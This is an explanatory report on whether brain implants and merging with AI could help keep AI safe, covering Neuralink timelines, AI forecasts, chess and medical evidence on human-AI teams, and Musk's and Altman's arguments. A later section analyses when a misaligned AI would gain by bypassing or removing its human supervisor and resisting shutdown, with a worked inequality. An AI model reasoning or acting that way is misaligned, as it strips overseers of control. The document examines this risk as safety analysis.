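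But blood flow responds one to two seconds after the neurons do, and a faster scanner would not shorten the delay, because it occurs in the body. The response is also spread out over time, so it blurs together everything the neurons did in that period. In one to two seconds, a fast typist presses 10 to 20 keys, and Harrell's decoder makes 12 to 25 estimates of his speech. Blood-flow imaging might reveal someone's mood or the general subject of their thoughts, but it could hardly follow those thoughts letter by letter. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hundreds of studies, found that researchers had used ultrasound to map the brain's language areas but had not yet established that it could recover the language itself.

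Merge Labs' proteins are meant to solve this problem. They would sit in neurons and make the cells' activity visible to ultrasound, so the scanner would no longer have to wait for blood flow to change. The company has not said how it would get the proteins into the neurons. Core Memory assumes it would use gene therapy, and notes that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first devices would probably also need surgery, because they would sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain. A device worn outside the head would come later, if at all. Zhang adds that nobody knows whether years of ultrasound exposure are safe, and that using ultrasound to write to the brain as well as read from it is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

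Norman argues that restoring abilities and adding new ones "live on a continuum", because the same technology will eventually do both. That may be true of the hardware, but healthy people will compare the device with their own voice and hands, which it is still far from beating. They might also prefer Neuralink's threads, which a surgeon could perhaps remove, to a gene therapy that permanently changes their neurons. Blania himself expects the work to take "many years".

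### From clinical trials to mass use

An implant that spreads intelligence as widely as Musk wanted has to go through roughly these steps:

1. Small studies show that surgeons can put the device in safely and that it works.
2. A pivotal trial, the large study on which regulators base their decision, shows that the benefits outweigh the risks for one group of patients.
3. Regulators approve the device for those patients.
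4. Hospitals and insurers adopt it, and the company wins approval for other conditions.
5. Trials in healthy volunteers show a benefit large enough to justify brain surgery or gene therapy.
6. Regulators approve the device for healthy people.
7. Manufacturers, surgeons and repair services expand until millions of people can have one.

Neuralink is between the first step and the second. It has implanted more than 30 people, seven of them in a London feasibility study (UCLH BRC, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it start LINK, the first American pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface. This is not approval of the implant, as Silverman (2026) cautions in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. LINK will follow people with ALS for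 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If Neuralink finished the surgeries at the end of 2027, follow-up would finish at the end of 2029. The company might apply for approval earlier, on partial results, but it would be quick to have a product on sale in America before 2029.

Other countries may move faster. Blackwell (2026) reported in *A Paralyzed Man Just Typed 22 Words Per Minute With His Brain* that China had approved a commercial invasive implant by March 2026. But approval is only the third step, and the fifth is probably the hardest. Someone who cannot move or speak has a lot to gain from an implant and may accept the risk of bleeding, infection or slipping threads. A healthy volunteer would take the same risks for a device that is currently slower than talking. Implants also have to last.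 Scar tissue, tiny movements of the brain and broken electrodes can weaken the signal within months or years, according to *From Neurons to Conversation*, so some users would need further operations.

Implanting large numbers of people would also take time. If the number of people with Neuralink implants doubled every year from 30 in late 2026, it would pass 900,000 in 2041. To reach 1% of humanity in ten years, surgeons would have to operate on about 22,000 people a day. Neuralink is preparing for larger numbers by automating more of the surgery and passing the threads straight through the brain's outer membrane. Cochlear implants are safer and have a clear benefit, but after American regulators first approved one in 1984, it took until about 2022 for a million people to receive them.

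### When advanced AI might arrive

Musk gave the earliest date, saying at AI Startup School in June 2025 that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would certainly arrive by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, and forecasters still place superintelligence in the future.

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happened, Neuralink would still be following its first LINK patients at the time.

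The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked the panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) answered 2047. Musk's superintelligence is a higher bar, so it would presumably come later.

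If these dates are right, the timing argument against merging mostly disappears. If the number of implants doubled every year from 30, about 60 million people would have one by 2047. This projection assumes a great deal, including a device that healthy people want, but two decades is long enough for a technology to go from experiments to ordinary use.

The earlier dates deserve more weight. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the rapid progress of the following months, while the AI Futures Project relied partly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. But that group's forecasts also change quickly. Before this update, even its author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029. A sensible planner would take the earlier dates seriously without treating them as settled.

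Musk's record suggests that implants fall further behind schedule than AI does. In 2017 he hoped to have a product on the market in about four years. More than nine years later, Neuralink is only about to start the trial it needs before it can sell one in America. Superintelligence looks set to arrive at least a year later than he forecast, though nobody yet knows how much later.

### What people in the field decided

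In January 2023, sixteen researchers met for two hours to consider whether neurotechnology could help with alignment. Norman, who later co-founded Merge Labs, was one of the organisers. The participants sorted their ideas into six categories, including using brain recordings to train AI, enhancing people in general, whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer) and "cyborgism", the closest of the six to merging. They then split up to rank the categories by how long each would take, how feasible it was and how much it would help.

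They concluded that the ideas likely to help most were also the least feasible and would take the longest. Cyborgism also ranked as slow and hard, but the participants didn't think its success would do much for alignment. The feasibility question had told them to assume that good enough devices and AI methods would exist, so a low score meant doubt about the idea itself as well as the hardware.

The exercise was quick, and its results are orderings without probabilities or dates. The participants chose which ranking to work on, and nobody chose cost, so the organisers did that one themselves. Still, the results show that people who liked neurotechnology enough to attend the meeting already saw the schedule as its main weakness. The participants suggested, among other things, picking projects that could be ready in time or slowing AI down, which they thought would be difficult because so much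 money and ambition were going into speeding it up.

AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, reached a similar view. It had used its consulting profits to pay for research on brain interfaces, which it hoped would give people more control over their lives. As its staff came to expect advanced AI sooner, the company shifted its effort to alignment research, and it had published a research agenda by the end of 2023. Norman and his partners instead founded an interface company, Merge Labs. Their choice can make sense too, because Merge Labs also plans to treat patients, which would give it a reason to exist even if it came too late to affect AI safety.

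Collecting brain recordings to train AI doesn't require a mass market for implants. Harrell's implant has already produced 3,800 hours of recordings. Sergey Stavisky, who co-leads the UC Davis team, believes this is by far the largest set from one person that is detailed enough to show the activity of single neurons. The recordings come from the speech area of Harrell's brain, so they may contain little information about his values.

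### Whether AI could speed up the implants

Supporters of merging can reasonably object that all these dates are based on people continuing to develop neurotechnology at human speed. An AI better than any engineer could design electrodes, proteins and decoders much faster, and perhaps do decades of research in a few years.

Better software has already improved brain implants. It restored Arbaugh's cursor speed without another operation after his implant's threads slipped. Card and colleagues raised the accuracy of Harrell's system by switching to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Further advances in AI will probably improve decoders, and AI might also find materials that irritate the brain less or a gene therapy that spreads further.

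The time needed to test and adopt brain implants is hard to shorten. To learn whether an implant still works after two years, doctors have to leave one in somebody for two years. Animal tests and simulations can rule out bad designs earlier, but nobody understands the brain well enough yet to simulate how a particular person will react to a new implant. Surgeons also have to train, patients have to recover, and healthy people have to decide that they want the operation. Regulators could waive some of the testing in an emergency, but they would then be asking the public to accept, as a safety measure, brain surgery that had not been fully tested.

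A bigger problem is that an AI that speeds up neurotechnology will probably speed up its own development even more, because AI research consists mostly of software and experiments on computers. By the time it can compress decades of brain research into a few years, it may already be the system that people were supposed to merge with for protection. They would then have to trust it to design the device that connects it to their brains.

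That leaves a period in which AI is good enough to transform neuroscience but still weak enough for people to control. If the period lasted ten years, the implants might be ready. On the AI Futures Project's schedule, it could last about a year, unless governments or companies deliberately paused AI development at that point. Such a pause would give merging its best chance of arriving in time. But the pause would itself be keeping people safe, so the implants would have to offer some further benefit. The most obvious one is enabling people to still contribute to the work of a much more capable AI.

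## What a person adds to a stronger AI

Erler and Müller (2025) note in *AI as IA* that Musk's plan to save people from obsolescence by merging them with AI has little detail. The plan also assumes that a person and an AI together will do better work than the same AI alone. If so, employers and governments have a reason to keep people involved even after machines overtake them. Otherwise, an implant might let people take part, but anyone who wanted the best results would leave them out.

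An early reply to Musk in The Conversation predicted that the advantage of including people would be temporary. People might at first do things machines couldn't, such as making decisions that depend on context. As the machines improved, there would be less reason to include them.

### How the human part becomes the slow part

The blogger niplav argues in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that whichever partner is worse at most of a task limits what a human and an AI can achieve together. Once the AI is better, the person becomes the limit, because people think more slowly and the AI's increasingly strange concepts have to be translated into human ones. A company that removed the person would then overtake one that didn't.

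An illustrative example shows how large the delay could be. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an AI needs 0.01 seconds for each. A person takes over h of the steps and needs s seconds for each. The total time in seconds is:

T = 0.01 × (100 − h) + s × h

If the person handles five steps at ten seconds each, the task takes 50.95 seconds. Suppose the person spends four of those ten seconds reading the AI's message and typing a reply. Even if a perfect brain interface eliminated those four seconds, the person would still need six seconds to think at each step.

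| Arrangement | Human time (seconds) | AI time (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person handles five steps | 50 | 0.95 | 50.95 |
| The same, with a perfect interface | 30 | 0.95 | 30.95 |
| The same, with an AI ten times faster | 30 | 0.095 | 30.095 |

The interface saves 39% of the team's time, but the team still takes 31 times as long as the AI alone. A faster AI would make this ratio worse, because the AI alone would finish in a tenth of a second while the team would save less than one second. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. To get the team under two seconds, the person would have to handle each step, including thinking, in about a fifth of a second. If Zheng and Meister are right about the pace of human thought, no interface will make that possible.

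The time each task takes a person also matters when there is a lot of work. An AI running all day would finish 86,400 of these tasks. If each needed 30 seconds of human attention, keeping up with one copy of the AI would take 90 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, and a company could run thousands of copies.

The example leaves out the quality of the result, though. A bank loses little by taking half a minute to have a person check a huge payment, and the delay is worthwhile if that person sometimes stops a disastrous one. The slowness objection is strongest where rivals compete on speed, as in financial trading or cyberattacks. Elsewhere, its strength depends on whether the person improves the result.

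### Keeping up with a moving target

Enhancing people only postpones the problem, niplav argues. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the gain disappears when the AI becomes twice as capable. If AI doubled in ability every year, a twofold improvement in people would offset one year of AI progress, and a thousandfold improvement about ten years. People would have to keep improving at the same rate as the machines, and a brain has far less room for upgrades than a data centre.

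The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, accepted a version of this in 2001. He thought the connection would let people keep pace with AI for only another couple of decades. With yearly doubling, keeping pace for even twenty years would require a millionfold improvement.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a merged mind would be insignificant. He saw no point in merging, because the result would hardly differ from a pure AI. On this view, the person would not necessarily slow the machine down, because it could do nearly all the thinking without waiting for them.

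Together, these objections mean that the designer of a merged system has to choose between speed and human influence. The system is slow if important decisions have to pass through the human brain, but if they can bypass it, the person has little effect on what the system does.

Musk's numbers are close to those of de Garis. At AI Startup School in June 2025, he predicted that humans would eventually hold less than 1% of all intelligence, according to Roger's Note. He said that in a civilisation that used all the energy of its star, humanity's collective intelligence might be a billionth of the digital total, even if everyone had an IQ of 1,000. He gave no calculation, and the scenario is remote, but he had already assumed that enhancement worked extremely well. Making people another thousand times more intelligent would raise their share to only a millionth.

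People can supply a small share of the intelligence and still have a lot of influence. A company's director does a tiny fraction of its thinking but decides what it makes. Whether people could keep such a position alongside a stronger AI depends on what they contribute. Chess players have been learning what a person can add to a computer's play for almost thirty years.

### The rise and fall of human-computer teams in chess

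Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He wondered what would happen if people and machines played as partners. He wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the idea was to combine the best of both and produce the highest level of chess ever played. He held the first such game in 1998, according to *How To Become A Centaur*, a history of these teams. Players call the teams centaurs, after the half-human creatures of Greek myth.

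For a while, teams of humans and computers played chess better than any computer alone. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* recounts how two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament in 2005. They were good at choosing what to ask the programs and when to overrule them. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who used a computer badly.

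By the mid-2010s, computers playing alone had overtaken human-computer teams. How this happened matters for AI safety because the human partner had often been a supervisor. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person usually added little chess judgement and instead decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. As programs improved, this stopped being worthwhile. Choosing between programs became useful again when some worked on quite different principles, but by then another program was making the choice. Moving from playing to supervising had preserved people's role for only a few years.

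Correspondence chess gives people a better chance. Players have days to think about a move and may use computers, so time pressure and slow typing hardly matter. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, the 32nd world correspondence champion, describes what human work used to achieve. In one game, the programs of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to a certain draw. Edwards studied the position and found a rook move that led to a won endgame, too far ahead for the programs to detect.

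Then programs based on neural networks arrived. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game from that final, he planned to push his opponent's pawns into a bad position one step at a time. It took him 37 moves to force a single pawn forward, and he gave up the plan because the rules would have allowed a draw before he could finish. He thinks very long plans like this may be the main thing people can still contribute.

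The next final suggests that even this may not be enough. It ran from November 2022 to August 2025, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and ten players shared the title. The other ten games were wins only because one player, a former world champion, died during the event.

All the finalists had powerful computers, so the draws show only that no player added enough to beat another, not that people added nothing. Chess may also exaggerate the problem, because perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw and nobody can improve on that, while scientific research has no such limit.

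People dispute how far the lesson extends beyond chess. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) passed on the writer Gwern's claim that no useful human-machine combination will last more than ten years, because people will soon be only a liability. A commenter replied that chess, unlike most human activities, has a limited set of moves and no hidden information. Gwern answered that Kasparov and others had generalised from the same game when its results were encouraging. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection. A doctor, for example, may know something about a patient that nobody has written down.

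### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

Researchers have now tested such teams on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The study expressed the 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

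On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone but 0.23 below whichever of the person or the AI was better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would score at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores when working alone. Teams beat both partners, by 0.46, when the person was better than the AI, but scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better.

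One set of experiments illustrates the difference, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both of these tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one couldn't reliably judge when the AI was mistaken, so some of their corrections made the answers worse. If they are right, people would have trouble supervising a superintelligence, which would be better than them at everything.

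The type of task mattered too. Teams did worse than the better partner when they chose between fixed options, but scored 0.19 above it when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain was small enough to be due to chance. Teams may also have been improving, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss.

More recent evidence does not support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using almost entirely different studies. The 420 papers contained 1,955 comparisons. Teams beat people alone by 0.53, but scored 0.35 below the better partner in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone. AI agents searched for and read the studies, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, so some of the data may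 be wrong. The analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, so many of them tested models that are now out of date. Stronger models would probably make it even harder for a person to improve on the AI.

### Doctors who work with AI

Medicine has some of the most informative trials, because the participants are experts and often have more to add than lay volunteers. In a 2024 trial that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed about as well as doctors without it, and GPT-4 alone did much better. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve the teamwork. Seventy clinicians and an AI each gave a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which 23 physicians and an AI system worked on rare diseases from the first visit to the likely outcome.

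| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, diagnosis score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Shared diagnosis, accuracy | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Rare diseases, success from start to finish | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The two figures for shared diagnosis depend on whether the AI or the clinician went first, and neither was clearly different from the AI's own score. So a better method helped, as it had in chess, but it only brought the doctors up to roughly the AI's level. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial, in which doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer and did not reliably beat the model alone.

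Doctors sometimes trust an AI too much and sometimes too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists received false suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy at reading breast scans fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience protected them only partly. Other studies found that people ignored an AI that was right.

A faster connection would not obviously correct either mistake. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American physicians real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Those who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and sending more did not predict a better result. They often left the AI's good suggestions out of their plans, even with those suggestions on the screen. An implant would have delivered the advice sooner,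 but the physicians had trouble deciding what to do with it.

A defender of merging could reply that these doctors were only consulting an AI. In the merged mind that Musk imagines, the AI's answer would feel like the user's own idea, as the writer Tim Urban put it in an essay niplav quotes. People might then stop ignoring good advice, but they would probably also find it harder to reject bad advice because, unlike the radiologists, they could no longer tell which thoughts came from the AI.

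### Where people still improve the result

The best evidence that people have something to add also comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that physicians sometimes proposed appropriate treatments or tests that the AI had missed. If the physicians had kept their own good ideas and added the AI's, the combined plans would have been better than either the physicians' or the AI's. More than 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made on these cases were omissions, so a second list of ideas is valuable even when it comes from someone weaker overall.

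Dividing the work may help for a similar reason. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that other features of those studies could explain the pattern. Still, people would plausibly do less harm if they did only the parts they were good at instead of reviewing everything.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) suggests another method, which is to have the person and the AI judge separately and then combine their answers. This prevents the person from copying the AI's mistakes. The data include a study in which 21 specialists classified growths in 504 videos of the colon, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The AI was right in 79% of cases, which left room for improvement.

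Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, two doctors are each right 80% of the time, and all three make mistakes independently. A majority vote of the three is right 92.8% of the time, better than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 95%, the vote reaches only 94.4%, and the hospital would do better to ignore the doctors. The vote stops helping once the AI is right about 94% of the time. Doctors who knew when they were likely to be right could still improve on the AI beyond that point, but they would have to keep finding cases where their judgement deserved more weight than the AI's.

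People can therefore help a somewhat stronger AI, as long as they make different mistakes or know different things. None of the methods that worked in these studies needs a brain implant. The studies also give no reason to expect that people could improve the work of a system far more capable than they are.

### Reasons to keep people that do not depend on skill

Some defenders of a human role accept this. They argue that people should stay involved for reasons other than the quality of their work.

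Law is the simplest of these reasons. A government can require a human doctor, judge or officer to make certain decisions, whether or not an AI would make them better. Companies then can't win by removing people to go faster, because their product would be illegal. An interface would still help by speeding up the required human step. In the worked example, it cut the team's time by more than a third.

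The law's protection is limited, however, because work can move to countries without the rule, and a government at war may suspend it. The person's decision can also become a formality. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, while the number of scans each read in a month nearly doubled. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, and deaths did not increase. But someone who nearly always agrees and has twice as much to read might not notice if the AI starts making more mistakes.

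Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for human feedback at each step of a decision in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that this would make people less inclined to hand the overall planning to an AI, which would lower the chance of the AI acting against human values on its own. Buterin conceded that people using their hands could not keep up with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. So he proposed brain interfaces, which might cut the delay in communication from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps eventually running human minds on computers.

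This is a better argument for interfaces than the hope of adding skill, because a person can veto a bad plan without being able to write a good one. But requiring approval makes the delay much worse. If a person had to approve all 100 steps in the example, at ten seconds each, the task would take 1,001 seconds. A perfect interface would reduce that to 601 seconds, or about ten minutes, while the AI could do the task alone in one second. If only one developer required approvals, it would lose business to rivals that dropped them. Buterin's plan could survive if all the serious developers had to follow it, and faster approvals might make such an agreement easier to keep. But the plan would depend mostly on the agreement, and people could start by using keyboards to approve steps.

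Musk has suggested a role that takes far less time, in which people are the AI's "source of will". He compares it to the brain, where the cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system but spends much of its effort satisfying the limbic system's desires. A superintelligence might serve human desires in the same way. People would then matter because they want things, and they might still fill that role with only a billionth of all intelligence.

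Competition on speed is less of a problem for this idea than for the others. Someone who spends ten seconds stating a goal before an AI carries out a million steps has added only 0.1% to the time. But the idea is also a weak argument for implants, since most goals can be typed in a few sentences. The AI would still need a reason to act on people's wishes, however they conveyed them.

The comparison with the brain doesn't supply that reason. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and neither can survive without the other, but an AI could run well without its human partner. niplav points out that if the two wanted different things, the AI would have a motive to remove the person, who might otherwise interfere with its plans. Musk's idea therefore works only if the AI already wants to do what people want, or if connecting it to a brain would somehow make it want to.

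## Whether a direct connection would give AI human goals

Musk and Sam Altman have each made a well-known argument that a direct connection would align an AI's goals with people's. Altman's argument is about rivalry between species, and Musk's is about how the parts of a brain work together.

### Altman's rival species

In his 2017 blog post "The Merge", Altman predicted that two species competing for dominance would come into conflict. He expected people to build superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first. Humanity would then either serve as the boot loader for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He hoped for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

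His premise that AI would want to dominate is open to doubt, because an AI's goals depend on how its developers train it. But almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more computers, more money and less interference. An AI could therefore compete with people for control without valuing control for its own sake.

A bigger problem with the argument is that belonging to the same species does not prevent conflict, as human wars show. The members of Altman's team would get along because they care about each other, and he doesn't explain how linking a brain to a computer would make an AI care about people. An AI that already cared about people could join the team without the link.

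Altman also gave an example that counts against his argument. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. The algorithms behind the feeds optimise for whatever their creators choose. Altman wrote that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" and was angry and unhappy more often. He was already closely connected to systems that served other people's goals, and a faster connection would probably have made things worse.

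### Musk's layers

Musk has offered a reason why a direct connection would give AI human goals. Tim Urban interviewed him for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017), which quotes him as saying that the more separate an AI is from people, "the more likely it is to turn on us". In Musk's view, a fast enough link would end that separation, and the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. He thinks the cortex mostly serves the limbic system, so by analogy an AI layer would serve the whole person.

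Musk also expected the AI to feel like part of the person: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Urban explained that hungry people say they are hungry, not that their limbic system is, and that a disagreement with the AI would likewise feel like being in two minds. The idea made sense to him one night, but he lost his grasp of it the next day while trying to explain it to a friend.

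Even if an AI felt like part of someone, it might not share their goals. In Urban's own example of inner conflict, a person's limbic system drives them to put off work while their cortex drives them to start. A smoker's craving feels like their own, yet it can defeat a sincere plan to quit. An AI could work against a person in the same way, and they might take longer to suspect it than they would suspect a separate machine.

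Musk's evidence that the cortex serves the limbic system is mostly about sex. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said that people put a "massive amount" of thought into getting sex, usually with no intention of having children. Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering. Musk replied that not everybody does, but he accepted that some goals are "fairly cerebral", citing his own wish to understand the universe. This concession weakens the analogy, because if the cortex can have goals that don't come from the limbic system, an AI above the cortex could have goals that don't come from either.

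The analogy also depends on why the cortex serves older drives at all. There are at least three plausible reasons, and an implant would not reproduce any of them by itself:

| What ties the cortex to older drives | Whether an implant would tie an AI in the same way |
|---|---|
| Reward signals in the brain shape what it learns to pursue, throughout life | Only if developers also trained the AI on such signals |
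| It dies if the body dies | No, because the AI could run on other computers without this person |
| It has never existed apart from the rest of the brain | No, because developers would have trained the AI before connecting it |

Engineers might try to make the AI depend on its user, for instance by building it to shut down if the user dies. That would give the AI a reason to keep the user alive, but not a reason to do what the user wants.

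Training is more promising, because developers can shape an AI's goals with rewards. But they already do this with people's ratings, and training would shape the AI's goals whether the rewards came from a keyboard or an electrode. Musk's own example also shows how training can go wrong. Sex evolved to be rewarding because it led to children, but people invented contraception, which lets them have the reward without the children. An AI trained to satisfy the limbic system's drives might also find a shortcut, such as using the implant to stimulate pleasure directly.

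Musk told Urban that an AI linked to the will of many people would have the effects they want, because those effects would be "a function of their will". This doesn't follow. A social media feed is a function of what its users click on, but many of them regret the hours they spend on it.

niplav calls the comparison with the limbic system "leaky", because the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. (An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that best achieve its goal.) People can live with their cravings partly because a craving can't outplan them. In fairness to Musk, he puts the AI in the cortex's place, so in his version the more intelligent party is the one that serves. That deals with the difference in intelligence but not the difference in goals, since the AI would arrive with goals it had learned elsewhere.

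### If the AI is aligned already, and if it is not

niplav turns this into a dilemma. If an AI already wants what people want, nobody needs an implant to align it. If it does not, it has a motive to bypass or remove the person connected to it. niplav assumes that the AI is a maximiser, meaning that it pursues its goal as far as it possibly can. Future systems may not be like that, but the incentive exists in a weaker form for any AI that cares how its plans turn out.

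A simple inequality describes the incentive. The AI gains by bypassing the person when

q × L > C

Here q is the chance that the person will block a plan, L is how much the AI would lose by its own standards if they did, and C is how much it would lose by bypassing them, including the risk of getting caught. With q at 0.1, L at 50 and C at 20, the expected loss from being blocked is 5, which is less than C, so the AI does better not to bypass the person. If a brain interface helps the person notice more and q rises to 0.6, the expected loss becomes 30, which is more than C, and the AI does better to bypass them. Improving supervision can therefore make a badly aligned AI more dangerous, unless it also makes bypassing the person harder.

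An AI that shares someone's goals loses little when they stop one of its plans, and gains if the plan was a mistake. This suggests a way out of the dilemma, because alignment comes in degrees. Developers might produce an AI that mostly wants the right things but makes errors. Such an AI would have little reason to resist correction, and a closer link might help people correct it more often. Musk said something similar when Urban pointed out that an implant user would still think far more slowly than a computer. He admitted that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct".

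niplav, though sceptical overall, describes several ways this could work. The AI could present possible outcomes, the person could signal how desirable each one is, and the AI could look for ways to reach the best. The person could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and stop a suspicious line of thought. Or people could do the long-term planning themselves and leave only the short-term steps to the AI. This last design raises C, because the AI would lack the part it needed to pursue a long plan of its own. It would work only for as long as developers resisted adding a faster artificial planner, and competition would push them to add one.

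This is the best case for merging as a safety measure, but it covers only mistakes that people notice. An AI could agree with its user on nearly everything but disagree about whether the user may switch it off. Its average error would then be small, even though its worst would be disastrous. And niplav points out that someone at a keyboard could probably do all the same things more slowly. If a plan takes a week to understand, the time saved would hardly matter.

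### Brain recordings as training data

A more modest proposal avoids the dilemma because it applies during training, while people can still change the AI's goals. When people compare an AI's answers, developers commonly train a second model to predict which ones they will choose, then adjust the AI so that its answers score well with that model. A single choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't reveal why the person made it.

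Brain recordings could supply some of that missing detail, as Robert Long suggested. He also considers using them to work out what people value, which is often unclear from behaviour alone. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts, and a recording that showed fear would help an AI tell the difference.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) makes a similar but more general case. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, argues that everything people write or click comes from their brain activity but reveals only part of it, so brain recordings could contain information that no amount of text would. Donoso calls one version of the idea "reinforcement learning from human brain" and proposes saving the scarce recordings for the most valuable training steps. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

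*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer. It compares training AI on brain data to process supervision, in which developers reward an AI for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. Brain recordings might show the steps behind judgements that people find hard to explain, such as whether to trust someone. An AI that learned those steps might make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar situations than one that learned only the answers.

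Mineault and colleagues think brain data would be worth using if behaviour cannot reveal the information at all, or if brain data costs less per useful bit. They call the second condition "a high bar" because companies can collect ratings cheaply over the internet. In the published results they compared, speech implants had reached 13 bits per second and brain scanners about 7, not far from the 10 of ordinary behaviour. A headband that measures blood flow with infrared light managed 0.078, or about one bit every 13 seconds. These rates come from people who were trying to communicate, so they are weak evidence of how much a recording reveals about someone's values.

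### What the experiments have found

Most experiments so far have used simulated robots and simple judgements. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used error potentials, brief electrical responses that occur when someone sees a mistake and that scalp electrodes can detect. A simulated robot arm had to move a can to a target without hitting other objects. Software estimated the probability that each recording contained an error potential, and the arm earned more reward when that probability was low. Kim compared this reward with one that only rewarded success and penalised collisions, and with a detailed reward hand-designed by engineers.

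| Reward | Success early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With brain signals added | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| With a hand-designed reward added | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The brain signals helped, even though the software was right only 70% to 90% of the time for most people. But the recordings came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. Kim replayed the recordings during training, so none of the 12 saw the arm that their signals were used to judge.

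In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University used the slower infrared headband to record 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot and two video games. Their software classified the play as good or bad from the recordings. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 67%, while guessing would get about 50%. With three levels of quality, it averaged 46%. It did poorly on new people, but a small sample of a new person's data improved its two-way score by 17% and its three-way score by 41%.

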